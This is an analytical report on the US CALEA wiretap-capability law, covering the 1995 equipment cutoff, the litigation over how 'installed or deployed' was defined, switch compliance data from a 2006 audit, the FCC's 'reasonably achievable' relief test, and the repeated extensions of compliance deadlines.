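The FBI did define the phrase that determined which switches qualified in the first place. Its 1997 rules required equipment on a specific switch to be "operable and available for use by the carrier's customers" by the cutoff. The industry argued that "deployed" covered any equipment that was commercially available by then. The two readings produced different results for identical machines:

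| Situation on January 1, 1995 | Eligible under the FBI's rule? | Eligible under the industry's reading? |
|---|---|---|
| Switch already serving customers | Yes | Yes |
| Switch installed but not yet turned on | No | Yes |
| Switch in storage or on order | No | Yes |
| Model on sale, but carrier buys it later | No | Yes |

Two wireless trade groups, the Cellular Telecommunications Industry Association and the Personal Communications Industry Association, sued the FBI over the definition. In their *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, dated April 27, 1998, they argued that the FBI had given "installed" and "deployed" the same meaning. They described a carrier with two identical switches, one in service on January 1, 1995 and the other a day later. The government could pay to modify the first, but the carrier would have to modify the second at its own expense or face fines of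 up to $10,000 a day.

The associations also described what would happen if a new company entered a market and installed the same type of switch as its established competitor. The new company would have to pay someone to develop wiretap software for that switch. The competitor could then use the software on its exempt equipment, and the government would avoid the development cost.

The associations' real-world example was GSM, a digital mobile phone standard developed in Europe. Commercial service began in 1991, and by 1993 there were 36 GSM networks in 22 countries. The United States auctioned the radio spectrum for it in 1994, so most American GSM networks came into service after the cutoff. The associations said the FBI had told the industry that these networks qualified for no reimbursement. They replied that the technology had been in use around the world well before 1995, and that at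 least one American carrier had installed it by then.

The FBI mainly answered that Congress had chosen the date and the Bureau had no power to change it. When a commenter on the cost rules suggested using the date of manufacture instead, the FBI replied that the statute refers to installation or deployment. FBI spokesman Barry Smith also defended the date on its merits in RCR Wireless' *ASSOCIATIONS SAY CALEA SUIT IS THE WILL OF THE PEOPLE*. He argued that Congress had picked it after consulting the industry, and that companies that knew the requirements in 1994 could begin to plan for them during research and development.

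The FBI's reading had a practical advantage because the industry's was hard to reconcile with a cutoff meant to limit what the government paid. Under the industry's reading, the exempt group would have kept growing as long as carriers bought models that had been on sale in 1994. Every American GSM network might have qualified, no matter when its owner built it.

Smith's argument about planning is weaker. The industry did not publish a technical standard until December 1997, and the FCC did not expect compliant equipment to be generally available until the end of 1999. A carrier that needed a switch in 1996 had no compliant one to buy. For about five years, "new" equipment needed retrofitting just as old equipment did, but the carrier had to pay for it. In its 2001 proposal, the FBI accepted that carriers could not install technology that did not exist, but it applied this reasoning only to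 upgrades of old switches. An established company could upgrade an exempt switch in 1996 and keep the exemption, while a newcomer that installed its first switch that year had no exemption.

The federal district court in Washington upheld the FBI's definition of "installed or deployed" on August 28, 2000, as the Bureau noted in its 2001 Federal Register proposal. By then, the courts had combined two industry lawsuits against the FBI, according to RCR Wireless' *NEVER-ENDING CALEA FIGHT CONTINUES IN COURT, AT FCC*. The telephone association appealed part of its case, but the appeal concerned only capacity, as Williams explained in the 2002 opinion, so the ruling on the definition stood.

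### Attempts to move the cutoff

Wireless companies also asked Congress to change the cutoff date. In October 1997, the cellular association testified that new services and equipment had reached the market since the cutoff, and that many of its members had not existed then (*1997 Congressional Hearings*, 1997). On June 22, 1998, the House voted to move the cutoff to October 1, 2000, but Gregson reported that the Senate was not expected to take up the legislation.

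RCR Wireless reported that the industry tried again that October and came close, until Attorney General Janet Reno warned that the change could cost the government more than $2 billion. That was over four times the $500 million Congress had authorized for the whole program. The cutoff did not change, and the wireless industry made changing it a priority for the next Congress.

Reno had a reason to emphasize the cost, but $2 billion was not implausible. A year later, five manufacturers expected about $1.25 billion in revenue from the required features, not counting carriers' installation costs. Her warning was harder to reconcile with the FBI's 1994 prediction to Congress that the cost of future equipment would be minimal because manufacturers would design the capability in. If manufacturers had been doing that, paying for equipment installed between 1995 and 2000 should not have cost billions.

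If the date in section 109(d) had moved along with the one in section 109(a), every switch installed through September 2000 would have been exempt until the government paid to modify it. Congress would have had to find the extra money or accept that equipment from several more years might have no working wiretap software. Without new funding, a later cutoff would have been worse for the FBI than the existing one.

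The associations presented their campaign as popular. A poll commissioned by the cellular association found that 70 percent of 940 people wanted the government, not consumers, to pay for CALEA upgrades. Since consumers are also taxpayers, the result is weak evidence of whether people wanted to spend the money at all.

### Effects on competition

The cutoff divided the industry. The wireless groups had delayed their lawsuit, hoping the landline carriers' and equipment manufacturers' associations would join, but both declined. The landline association cited differences among its members. RCR Wireless also pointed to a financial conflict. More than 2,000 licenses had gone to companies offering personal communications services, a newer kind of mobile phone service, and none of their equipment qualified for the $500 million. Including it would have left less money for the landline companies, which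 owned most of the old switches.

Because the exemption depended on the age of the equipment, established cellular carriers that converted from analog to digital after the cutoff also had to pay to make their new systems comply. But a newcomer had only new equipment, so it could not spread the expense over a mostly exempt network. The associations did not estimate the size of this disadvantage in their complaint.

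The FBI's software licenses removed much of the problem described in the complaint. Because the licenses covered new switches as well as old ones, the government financed the development that new companies with Nortel or Lucent equipment would otherwise have had to finance for their competitors. The FBI bought no license from Ericsson, however, so carriers that had bought Ericsson switches after the cutoff still faced the problem.

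Even when the software was free, a newcomer had to install and activate it by the deadline, while an established carrier could leave it off its old switches until the government paid for the work. Activation cost little compared with the software itself, so the established carrier may have benefited more from being allowed to wait than from being reimbursed.

### How many old switches complied

The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General collected figures for its 2006 audit that make it possible to compare old and new equipment within the same companies. Auditors asked five landline carriers, which they did not name, how many of their switches complied:

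| Landline carrier | Pre-1995 switches | Compliant | Share | Newer switches, all compliant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,900 | 0 | 0% | 300 |
| B | 634 | 634 | 100% | 113 |
| C | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 270 |
| D | 1,311 | 989 | 75% | 380 |
| E | 290 | 1 | 0.3% | 222 |
| Total | 4,135 | 1,624 | 39% | 1,285 |

Every newer switch complied, compared with 39 percent of the older ones. Carriers with unfinished work on older switches told the auditors that they were waiting for the FBI to reimburse them before starting or completing activation, as the exemption allowed.

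Compliance varied widely among the carriers behind the 39 percent average. Carriers B and D accounted for all but one of the compliant old switches, while A and E together had activated one out of 2,190. Carrier A owned almost half of the old switches in the sample, and without it the compliant share would be 73 percent.

Carrier C reported that some of its 270 switches might predate the cutoff, but it had inherited many of the switches from other companies and did not know how many were that old. The FBI's definition gave each switch a single qualifying date, but a company might no longer have the records to apply it after ten years and several acquisitions.

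Five carriers is a small sample, although their 4,135 old switches were about a third of the national total in the FBI's earlier data. The larger weakness is that the carriers reported their own results. They had reason to overstate compliance for newer equipment, where admitting a failure meant admitting a violation, and to understate it for old equipment if they hoped to be paid for the work. Both incentives would make the gap between newer and old equipment look wider than it was.

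Three wireless carriers told the auditors that all 872 of their switches, which were installed after the cutoff, complied. Yet some wireless carriers acknowledged that the industry had introduced push-to-talk service, which lets a phone work like a two-way radio, without a way to intercept it. Investigators therefore could not necessarily tap every service a customer used, even if the switch complied.

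Even with these caveats, a gap between 39 and 100 percent is too wide for reporting alone to explain. The price of the software does not explain it either, since the licenses covered switches of any age. Old switches may have been harder to modify, but carrier B had modified all 634 of its old switches, so the work was feasible on a large scale. The most likely explanation is the one the carriers gave, that they had to comply on newer switches and could wait for payment on older ones.

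Replacement would eventually have closed the gap, because new switches are not exempt. But more than a decade after the cutoff, old switches still made up about 80 percent of the landline equipment that these carriers could date. In 2008, the FBI noted in the Federal Register that carriers had upgraded or replaced a significant portion of the pre-1995 equipment. An exemption that ends at replacement, whether for telephone switches or AI chips, lasts as long as owners keep the old machines running. CALEA gave carriers one more reason to keep their old switches, although the switches' useful life probably mattered far more.

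## The "reasonably achievable" test and the cost of newer equipment

For equipment installed after the cutoff, a carrier could avoid the cost of compliance only if the FCC found under section 109(b) that compliance was not "reasonably achievable". The provision was meant to protect carriers from costs that nobody could estimate in 1994. According to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, the FCC had never granted relief under it by March 2006.

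### How a petition works

The procedure appears in the U.S. Code's *Payment of costs of telecommunications carriers to comply with capability requirements*:

1. A carrier "or any other interested person" petitions the FCC about equipment, a facility or a service that the carrier installed after the cutoff.
2. The FCC notifies the Attorney General.
3. The FCC has one year from the filing to decide whether complying would mean "significant difficulty or expense" for the carrier or for the people who use its network. It must consider eleven factors.
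4. If the FCC finds that compliance is not reasonably achievable, the carrier can apply to the Attorney General for payment.

The FCC must decide a petition within one year, but a carrier can file one at any time. Filing does not suspend the duty to comply. In an August 1999 policy statement, the FCC reasoned that pausing the deadline for every petitioner would amount to an automatic extension. A carrier that had not yet complied could therefore spend a year in violation while it waited for a decision.

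The same policy statement confirmed that equipment manufacturers and their trade associations could file petitions, but it limited what a petition could be about. In March 1998, the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, had told the FCC that complying with the industry's technical standard was not reasonably achievable. According to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, the group wanted the FCC to delay CALEA indefinitely while the industry wrote a narrower standard. The FCC decided in 1999 that section 109 was for specific carriers' compliance problems and that nobody could use it to reargue the standard.

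### The eleven factors

Congress listed factors (A) to (K) without grouping them. The table sorts them by what they protect to make them easier to follow. The right-hand column gives the evidence the FCC requested in its *Second Report and Order and Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2006), the agency's most detailed treatment of the test.

| Interest protected | Factors in the statute | Evidence the FCC wanted |
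|---|---|---|
| Public safety | (A) Effect on public safety and national security | Submissions from law enforcement; the number of surveillance requests the carrier received in the past five years |
| Privacy | (C) Privacy and security of communications that no order covers | Proof that the possible solutions, including outside services, could not protect customers |
| Telephone customers | (B) Effect on basic residential telephone rates | Relevant only to residential telephone companies under certain federal accounting rules |
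| The carrier's finances and network | (D) Cost-effective methods; (E) nature and cost of the equipment; (F) its operation; (H) the carrier's financial resources | The cost of every identified solution, specific harm to facilities or operations, balance sheets and sources of finance |
| Innovation and competition | (G) National policy of encouraging new technology; (I) effect on competition | A named technology that CALEA would keep off the market; specific, measurable harm to competition |
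| Designs that predate the law | (J) How far design and development had begun before January 1, 1995 | Seldom relevant to broadband or internet calling |
| Anything else | (K) Other factors the FCC considers appropriate | Decided case by case |

Congress set no dollar threshold and gave the factors no weights. In 1999, the FCC thought it was premature to favor any of them, although it expected to consider public safety in every case and privacy and innovation in many. In 2006, it decided to give more weight to national security and public safety. This made it harder for petitioners to succeed, because public safety is the factor most likely to favor compliance.

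Factor (J) partly addressed a problem with the 1995 cutoff. A switch designed in 1993 and installed in 1996 counted as "new" equipment, even though its designers could not have known about CALEA. Companies complained about this to the FCC in 1999, saying the FBI had defined "installed or deployed" too narrowly. The FCC replied that it had no authority over the FBI's definition but would take the age of a design into account where appropriate. Operators of the GSM networks that the wireless associations wanted the government to pay for could have made this argument in a petition.

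### What a successful petitioner gets

A favorable ruling does not guarantee payment. The Attorney General "may agree" to pay if Congress has provided the funds. If the Attorney General does not agree, the carrier counts as compliant for the equipment in question and does not have to modify it.

The payment may also be smaller than the one for old equipment. For equipment from before the cutoff, the Attorney General can pay "all reasonable costs" of modification. For newer equipment, the statute refers to the "additional reasonable costs" of making compliance reasonably achievable. If a modification cost $100,000 and a carrier could reasonably afford $40,000 of it, the government would apparently pay the other $60,000. The Justice Department can also choose which solution to fund, and the FCC believes the department should be able to choose the cheapest.

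Since the compliance fund closed with almost nothing in it, the Justice Department would need new money from Congress to pay a successful petitioner. Without that money, each petition the FCC granted would leave some equipment without the required capability, just as the unfunded exemption did for old switches. The Justice Department, which is a party to every section 109(b) case, therefore had good reason to oppose carriers' petitions.

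### The same phrase in two other provisions

"Reasonably achievable" appears three times in CALEA with different consequences:

| Provision | The question | The consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Section 107(c) | Can the carrier comply using technology available within the compliance period? | If not, the FCC can grant up to two more years. |
| Section 109(b) | Would compliance impose significant difficulty or expense? | If so, the Justice Department can pay or leave the equipment unmodified. |
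| Section 108 | Can the carrier comply using available technology, or could it have done so by acting in time? | If so, a court can order compliance, provided law enforcement has no reasonable alternative. |

As worded in the U.S. Code, section 108 prevents a carrier from avoiding a court order by waiting until it is too late to comply. Section 107(c) has no such clause, and its test depends mainly on what manufacturers have for sale.

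The FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (1998) applied the section 107(c) test. Nortel, Lucent and Ericsson had told the agency they could not supply compliant equipment by the October 1998 deadline. The FBI objected that the lack of an agreed standard was no excuse. The FCC found that no carrier could comply in time and extended the deadline for all of them at once. It did not need to examine any carrier's finances, because compliant equipment was not available at any price.

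Under section 109(b), by contrast, the lack of a product is not enough to justify relief. The FCC explained in 2006 that Congress had mentioned available technology in section 107(c) but not in section 109(b). A small company whose supplier sells working software at a ruinous price therefore has a weak case for more time but a good one for financial relief, while a large company with no software to buy has a better case for more time. However, the FCC also said that it could consider a small carrier's finances and bargaining power when deciding on an extension.

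The FCC also ruled in 2006 that section 107(c) covers only equipment installed before October 25, 1998. For anything newer, a section 109(b) petition became the only way to seek relief from the capability requirements.

### How the FCC narrowed the test

The FCC's 1999 policy statement had been fairly encouraging to carriers. The FCC would count only costs that a carrier would not have incurred without CALEA, which excluded general overhead and ordinary network upgrades. It expected these extra costs to be low for carriers that could add wiretap software during a routine upgrade. But it would generally not consider compliance reasonably achievable if a carrier had to change suppliers to buy expensive new switches, or replace expensive facilities. It would also consider a lack of compliant products if the carrier gave specific evidence.

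By 2006 the FCC was describing section 109(b) as a provision for "extraordinary cases". A carrier now had to show that it had examined every possible solution and that each would impose significant difficulty or expense. These included buying equipment from a manufacturer, hiring an outside company to handle wiretaps, sharing a system with another carrier, and developing its own solution. The FCC would probably dismiss a petition that left out a solution the agency knew about.

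The FCC also required the carrier to document a sustained effort to comply, with records of its negotiations with manufacturers and outside services and copies of all offers, bids and price lists. Pointing out that no standard existed or that suppliers had nothing to sell was not enough. The FCC gave broadband and internet-calling companies 18 months to comply and required them to keep these records throughout. It expected few if any of them to have a convincing case before that period ended.

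General claims that a price was too high were not enough either. Carriers had to itemize their costs and express them in present value, so that payments made at different times could be compared. They also had to separate the cost of wiretapping from that of other features. This could be difficult because, as the Justice Department and a telecommunications consulting firm both told the FCC, manufacturers often bundled wiretap software with unrelated upgrades. The FCC asked petitioners to document any bundling. It also reminded manufacturers that CALEA requires them to charge a reasonable price and warned that it might investigate.

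Some small carriers asked to file jointly to share the work and the $5,200 filing fee. The FCC refused because carriers differ in their equipment, costs and finances, so it would have to split up any joint petition to judge each case. Their finances do differ, but small carriers that used the same switch and faced the same price from its supplier could have used much of the same evidence.

Even a carrier whose petition succeeded would get only temporary relief. The relief ends when the carrier replaces the equipment, significantly upgrades it or makes another major modification, and the carrier must then comply or file a new petition. The FCC can also set an expiry date in advance or reconsider if circumstances change. The FCC took the upgrade rule, including the undefined term "significantly upgraded", from the exemption for old equipment.

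There is a good argument for much of this strictness. If carriers were allowed to present just their preferred solution, they would have little reason to look for a cheaper one, and the government might have to choose between paying an inflated bill and going without wiretap capability.

One requirement seems to go beyond the statute, though. The FCC wanted evidence that a carrier "cannot afford" to comply through upgrades or retrofits, while Congress had required only "significant difficulty or expense." A profitable company can face a significant expense it can pay. In 1999, the FCC had expected replacing costly equipment to qualify in most cases, without mentioning whether the carrier could afford it. Elsewhere in the 2006 order, the agency used the statute's wording, so it is unclear which standard it would apply in a close case.

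The FCC made one concession to small rural carriers. If the industry had produced no standard or solution, a carrier with little money might satisfy the requirement for sustained effort by presenting a single workable solution. The carrier would still have to prove that it could not reasonably bear the cost.

### Whether anyone has succeeded

The Inspector General reported in 2006 that the FCC had granted no section 109 petitions, but did not say how many carriers had filed one. The FCC may have rejected some petitions, but it seems more likely that it received hardly any, because carriers could more easily get extensions under section 107(c). The FCC had granted hundreds of these extensions since June 2000, and had predicted in 1999 that they would make section 109 relief necessary only in unusual cases. The FBI's free software licenses had also removed one of the largest expenses for many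 carriers.

The FCC seems to have expected few section 109(b) petitions, even though closing section 107(c) to newer equipment might have led more carriers to file them. Federal agencies must estimate the paperwork they impose, and the FCC's *Supporting Statement* (2007) estimated 25 petitions a year, at 80 hours each. It cut the estimated total from 29,680 hours to 2,000. At 80 hours per petition, the earlier total would have covered 371 petitions.

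The FCC's estimate of how many petitions carriers would file kept falling. Its *Supporting Statement* (2014) mentions both 25 and 10 petitions but uses 10 in its calculations. Its *Supporting Statement* (2025) allows for five, so the procedure remains open. None of the three documents gives the number of petitions carriers actually filed. In 2025 the FCC revised its forecast for another CALEA filing to match the number it was receiving, but it left the estimate of five petitions unchanged, so that figure may be little more than a placeholder.

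These documents show no grant after 2006, but the FCC could have made one without announcing it. According to guidance in the FCC's *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA)*, the agency presumes that all filings and orders in a section 109(b) case are confidential. Secrecy makes sense because a petition would identify a network that police cannot fully tap, but it also leaves carriers with no published rulings from which to learn how much expense is "significant."

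### An invented example

In an invented example, a rural broadband company has 2,000 subscribers who each pay $50 a month, for revenue of $1.2 million a year. It can buy wiretap equipment for $100,000 and maintain it for $4,000 a year, or it can pay an outside service $25,000 a year.

The company compares the two options over five years. Future payments cost less in today's money, because the company can invest the cash until they are due. At a discount rate of 8 percent, a $25,000 payment due in one year has a present value of $25,000 ÷ 1.08, or about $23,150. For a payment of $C$ at the end of each of the five years, the present value is:

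$$C \times \frac{1 - 1.08^{-5}}{0.08} \approx 3.993 \times C$$

| | Buy equipment | Rent a service |
|---|---|---|
| Payment at the start | $100,000 | $0 |
| Payment at the end of each year | $4,000 | $25,000 |
| Simple five-year total | $120,000 | $125,000 |
| Present value | about $116,000 | about $99,800 |

Buying is $5,000 cheaper in the simple total, but renting is about $16,000 cheaper in present value. Over seven years, buying would instead be cheaper, at about $120,800 compared with about $130,200 for renting. The FCC did not prescribe a discount rate or a number of years. It required only that carriers follow their own and the industry's best practices and treat every solution the same way.

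This company would probably not qualify. Renting would cost about 2 percent of its revenue, or $1.04 per subscriber each month. The company may prefer to own its equipment, but it cannot base its case on the $116,000 option when a cheaper one is available.

A company with 150 subscribers and the same prices would have a stronger case, because the same service would cost 28 percent of its $90,000 annual revenue, or almost $14 per subscriber each month. It would still have to show that it could not share a system with a neighboring carrier or get a loan or government assistance. Having received no wiretap requests in five years would help its case on public safety.

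Even then, filing might not be worthwhile. In 2007 the FCC estimated that a petition would take 80 hours of work at $150 an hour. With the 2006 filing fee, the total would be $17,200, not counting any engineering studies. If a successful petition saved the smaller company the full $99,800, the company would need a chance of winning above about 17 percent for filing to make financial sense. If it expected to replace its equipment after two years, which would end the relief, the saving would drop to about $44,600 and the required chance would rise to about 39 percent. Since there are no known grants, a company might reasonably decide to pay for the service instead.

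### Who paid when the government did not

The FCC confirmed in 2006 that carriers without section 109(b) relief had to either absorb the expense as a cost of doing business or try to recover it from their subscribers.

Companies whose prices the government did not regulate, including wireless carriers, could recover the money from subscribers most easily, because they could raise prices as far as competition allowed. But a new company that did so risked losing customers to an established rival with exempt switches. Regulated telephone companies needed permission to raise their rates. They could ask the FCC to let them recover the federal share of their costs, but nobody had determined what that share was. The FCC had asked a board of federal and state regulators to recommend how to divide the costs by August 2005, and in May 2006 the FCC was still waiting for the recommendation.

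Some carriers wanted to recover part of the cost from the agencies that requested wiretaps. Federal wiretap law already entitled them to reasonable expenses for carrying out an order, and they argued that these expenses could include a share of their investment in CALEA equipment. The FCC had suggested this in 2002, when it confirmed that carriers had to provide four disputed punch-list features and cited recovery through wiretap fees as one of several factors that would reduce the burden.

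In 2006 the FCC decided that this suggestion was wrong. A carrier could charge for carrying out a particular wiretap, but not for developing, buying or installing the capability. The FCC reasoned that Congress had specified in section 109 when the government would pay for that capability, and had separately allowed carriers to seek recovery from subscribers. Congress had also amended other parts of the wiretap law when it passed CALEA but left the provision on expenses unchanged. The Justice Department had argued that higher fees would let carriers do an "end-run" around section 109(b).

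This reading of the statute is persuasive, but it deprived carriers of a source of money that the FCC had cited when it required the four features. Higher fees would also have given police agencies a reason to limit their requests, which was one of Jerry Berman's concerns in 1994. But they would have done little for many small companies. According to the Inspector General's 2006 audit, some carriers told the FCC that they had never received a wiretap request, and without requests they could not have collected fees.

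Carriers with few customers objected that much of the cost of compliance did not depend on the number of subscribers, so they had to recover more from each one. They also told the FCC that they lacked the bargaining power to get good prices from manufacturers. The Rural Cellular Association and a group led by United Utilities suggested spreading the costs across the industry through a national surcharge or a shared pool.

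The FCC rejected both ideas, arguing that they would create more administrative work for carriers and give them little incentive to keep their costs down. The weak incentive is a serious problem for any pool that repays whatever a carrier spends, as the FBI's experience with inflated proposals had shown. It would matter less if the pool paid each small carrier a fixed amount, since a carrier that spent less could keep the difference. In the order, the FCC did not discuss a fixed payment, but told small carriers that they could each file a section 109(b) petition if they could not reasonably afford to comply.

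## How the telephone deadline moved from 1998 to 2006

Carriers that could not comply usually asked the FCC for more time under section 107(c). By mid-2004, about 400 of them were asking for extensions to June 30, 2006, which would lengthen the original four-year compliance period to almost twelve years.

The later dates did not all cover the same obligations. Two of them concerned packet-mode communications, which travel in data packets, like internet traffic, rather than over a dedicated telephone circuit.

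| Deadline | What carriers owed by then | Who moved it, and why |
|---|---|---|
| October 25, 1998 | The four capabilities in section 103 | The FCC, for every carrier at once, because no compliant equipment would be ready |
| June 30, 2000 | The undisputed core of the industry standard | The FCC, carrier by carrier and usually with FBI support, because equipment was scarcer than expected |
| September 30, 2001 | Six punch-list features and packet-mode interception | The FCC, which suspended the punch-list date after a court set aside four of the features, and allowed seven more weeks for packet-mode |
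| November 19, 2001 | Packet-mode interception | The FCC, which gave petitioners preliminary extensions to November 2003 and then January 2004 while it considered their requests |
| June 30, 2002 | The six punch-list features, and the core standard for carriers with a first extension | The FCC, carrier by carrier, because carriers still reported technical or scheduling obstacles |
| June 30, 2004 | The same, for carriers with a second extension | Nobody formally; about 400 carriers asked for two more years, and the FCC had not ruled by March 2006 |
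| June 30, 2006 | The same, for carriers seeking a third extension | This was the date carriers requested, not one the FCC had approved |

The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General misprints the first date as October 28 in its 2006 audit. None of the dates applied to pre-1995 switches that were exempt. Capacity requirements had a separate deadline of March 12, 2001, according to the FBI's *Flexible Deployment Assistance Guide* (2001).

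### Why the FCC gave every carrier more time in 1998

On March 30, 1998, AT&T Wireless and two switch manufacturers, Lucent and Ericsson, asked the FCC for a two-year extension. Telephone companies, paging companies, manufacturers and the landline carriers' trade association then filed more than 20 similar requests. According to the FCC's *Petition for the Extension of the Compliance Date under Section 107* (1998), the order that decided these requests, every carrier that commented said no compliant equipment was on sale or would be by the deadline.

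Manufacturers did not want to finish a product while the FBI was challenging the industry's technical standard. Lucent and Ericsson said they had been developing equipment to that standard but had reached a stage where further work might waste significant resources. Omnipoint, a wireless carrier, argued that it would be unwise to buy equipment that a final standard could make inadequate. Nortel also blamed the FBI's delay in publishing its final capacity requirements.

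The FBI and the Justice Department opposed an industry-wide extension. Under CALEA, the absence of a standard does not excuse a carrier from complying, and the FBI thought the carriers were making that excuse. It also warned that delay would interfere with criminal investigations. Finally, it argued that carriers did not need an extension because it was already negotiating agreements with them and with manufacturers. The companies would promise to develop and install compliant equipment, and the federal government would promise not to sue them in the meantime.

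The FCC agreed that a missing standard was no excuse, but it found that the carriers had a standard and could not buy equipment that implemented it. Even Bell Emergis, which was close to finishing a system based outside the switch, elsewhere in the network, did not say it could deliver by October. Other companies were developing separate computers to process intercepted information, but these had to get the information from the switch. They could not provide any of the required capabilities until manufacturers upgraded the switch, and nobody had fully tested the computers.

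The shortage of equipment was more closely tied to the lack of an agreed standard than this reasoning suggests. The FBI said that manufacturers had waited for clear standards, and a few carriers seemed to agree. But the FCC only had to decide whether equipment was available, not who was to blame for the shortage.

When the FCC considered the effect on criminal investigations, it pointed out that the equipment would not be in place in October regardless of its decision. Carriers also still had to help with wiretaps as they had before CALEA.

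The FCC had several objections to the agreements not to sue. The FBI could not bind state and local police, who might still sue a carrier. Congress had given the power to grant extensions to the FCC, and widespread use of the agreements would let the FBI "extend the compliance date at will". Carriers that promised to follow the industry standard would also give up their right under CALEA to meet the requirements another way. The FBI would have to negotiate each agreement individually, and companies that could not reach one would probably petition the FCC anyway.

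The FCC still had to decide whether it could extend the deadline for all carriers at once. The FBI argued that the law allowed extensions only for individual carriers that asked for them. The FCC replied that in federal statutes the singular normally includes the plural. It also had a stronger, practical argument: no carrier could buy the equipment, so the answer would be the same for all of them, and the FCC might have to process thousands of nearly identical petitions. It almost certainly could not finish by October, so carriers that had applied on time could face lawsuits while they waited. The work would also take staff away from resolving the dispute over the standard.

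### How the FCC arrived at June 30, 2000

The FCC calculated the new deadline from the date of the industry standard:

1. The industry published the standard in December 1997.
2. Manufacturers would need about two years to develop equipment that met it, which led to December 31, 1999.
3. Carriers would need another six months to buy, test and install the equipment, which led to June 30, 2000.

Some carriers had asked for two years from the day the FCC settled the standard, and others for two years from October 1998. The FCC could grant neither, because section 107(c) limits an extension to two years from the day it is granted, which made September 10, 2000 the latest possible date. The FBI wanted an extension of no more than two years from December 1997. Even if manufacturers had finished their equipment on schedule, that would have left carriers no time to install it.

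The two-year estimate for development had broad support, but the six months for installation did not. Two trade associations asked for twelve months, the time the largest carriers would need to reach all their switches. The FCC replied that many carriers were smaller and that law enforcement's need was urgent, but the largest carriers still had to meet the same date. A twelve-month installation period, however, would have run to the end of 2000, past the legal limit for a single extension.

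The FCC also tried to keep the standards dispute from delaying all of the work. The FBI wanted to add nine features to the standard and privacy groups wanted to remove two, but nobody objected to the rest. The FCC required carriers to install the undisputed features by June 2000 and said it would consider a later date for any additions. Manufacturers could then start on most of the work without waiting for a final ruling.

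Commissioners Susan Ness and Michael Powell called the date "aggressive but achievable" and liked that it would not conflict with the industry's work on the year-2000 problem. Commissioner Harold Furchtgott-Roth voted for the extension of almost 22 months but preferred the full 24. He doubted that anyone could predict so precisely when compliance would be possible. He also criticized parties that demanded haste while trying to change the standard, a description that fits the FBI.

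The FCC called June 30, 2000 "a firm deadline" and said that further extensions should not be necessary, but it could not rule them out because CALEA lets carriers request more than one. It also declined to adopt the FBI's proposal for milestones during the extension, although it left open the possibility of setting some when it ruled on the standard. Milestones might have shown sooner that the equipment was running late, though they would not have produced it any faster.

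### How the standards dispute added to the delay

The standard was already late when the FCC based its calculation on it. An industry group began work on it in May 1995 and published it 31 months later, less than a year before the original compliance deadline. The FBI issued its own list of surveillance needs in June 1996, and the industry adopted many of them but left out the nine that became the punch list.

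In March 1998, the Justice Department and the FBI asked the FCC to add the nine features. The FCC took until August 1999 to decide, and required six of them. The FCC's *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (1999) gave carriers until September 30, 2001 to provide these features and packet-mode interception, 15 months after the core was due. The FCC considered this long enough because manufacturers had been studying the features for several years.

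A year later, a federal appeals court set aside the FCC's requirements for four of the six features. Tatel (2000), in *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission*, wrote that the FCC had not adequately explained why CALEA required them or how it had judged their cost. For the feature that captured digits dialed after a call connected, the FCC had also failed to explain how it would protect privacy. The FCC could still require the four features if it gave better reasons, so manufacturers and carriers could not safely drop them. They had to wait almost 20 months for the FCC to justify the requirements or abandon them.

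Twelve days before the September 2001 deadline, the FCC (2001) suspended it for all six punch list features, including the two that nobody had challenged in court. Industry and law enforcement broadly agreed, because carriers might otherwise have had to upgrade once for those two features and again for the other four.

The FCC did not suspend the packet-mode date. The cellular association had asked for another blanket extension, but this time the obstacle affected only the small percentage of carriers that used the technology. The FCC gave carriers until November 19 to comply or file individual petitions. Those that petitioned received preliminary extensions to November 19, 2003, and on that day the FCC's *The Wireline Competition and Wireless Telecommunications Bureaus Announce a Revised Schedule* (2003) moved the date to January 30, 2004. The FCC later set a separate deadline for broadband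 and internet calling.

The FCC's *Order on Remand*, released on April 11, 2002, again required all four features, with a fuller explanation, and set a June 30 deadline for all six. That gave carriers 80 days, less than half the six months the FCC had considered reasonable for installation in 1998. The FCC argued that carriers had known since October 2000 which features were under consideration. Five manufacturers had already combined all six in a single software upgrade. The deadline was also less demanding than it looked, because most of the extensions carriers already had for the core standard would also cover the new features.

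Four years had passed since the FBI's challenge, as long as Congress had allowed for the entire project. Yet the dispute formally postponed only the additional features. In a June 2002 petition, Qwest and three other companies estimated that the core standard already provided about 95 percent of the capabilities CALEA required. The companies had an interest in making the missing part look small, and a count of capabilities does not measure how much investigators need each one. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General still blamed the delay on landline equipment mainly on the slow development of standards, which litigation had prolonged.

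Carriers and the FBI blamed each other for the slow pace. One carrier's representatives told the auditors that the FBI seemed to oppose any standard that did not include everything it wanted. They suggested getting the basic requirements approved first and adding others later, much as the FCC had done with the core. The FBI replied that CALEA effectively let the industry decide what law enforcement needed. The Bureau had only one vote on the standards committees and had to go to the FCC to challenge a standard it disliked. It wanted the industry to have to explain why a requested feature was not feasible, so that the Bureau would not have to explain why police needed it.

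### How long the software took to develop

One carrier told the Inspector General's auditors that manufacturers generally took 18 to 24 months to develop CALEA software. This estimate is close to the two years the parties had broadly agreed on in 1998. Adding the FCC's six months for installation gives 24 to 30 months from an agreed requirement to a working feature.

Under that estimate, a standard published in December 1997 would lead to working equipment between December 1999 and June 2000. The FCC's deadline therefore allowed for the slow end of the normal range, but left no extra time for manufacturers that paused during the dispute or software that needed repairs.

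Carriers told the auditors that manufacturers had supplied flawed software that they later had to fix at significant expense, and suggested that the government provide a facility for testing it first. An FBI official thought that the broad wording of the standards sometimes led developers to misunderstand what to build. The work was also hard to reuse because each combination of carrier and manufacturer needed its own solution, and some carriers used different manufacturers in different parts of the country.

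### How flexible deployment worked

In April 2000, two months before the "firm" deadline, the FCC acknowledged that compliant equipment was less widely available than the industry had expected in 1998. *CALEA Section 103 Compliance and Section 107(c) Petitions* (2000) explained how carriers could request individual extensions, and in it the FCC encouraged them to join the flexible deployment program, which the FBI had started in January. Under this program, the FBI supported a carrier's request for more time if the carrier agreed to a schedule for each of its switches.

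The FBI described the procedure in its guide for the packet-mode round, which used a similar method to the first:

1. The carrier sent the FBI a list of its equipment, with the location, current software, past and planned upgrades, and number of recent wiretaps for each item.
2. The FBI treated equipment that police had previously used for wiretaps as high priority.
3. The FBI and the carrier negotiated a schedule. High-priority equipment came first, and the rest could wait for the carrier's normal software upgrades as long as the delay was reasonable.
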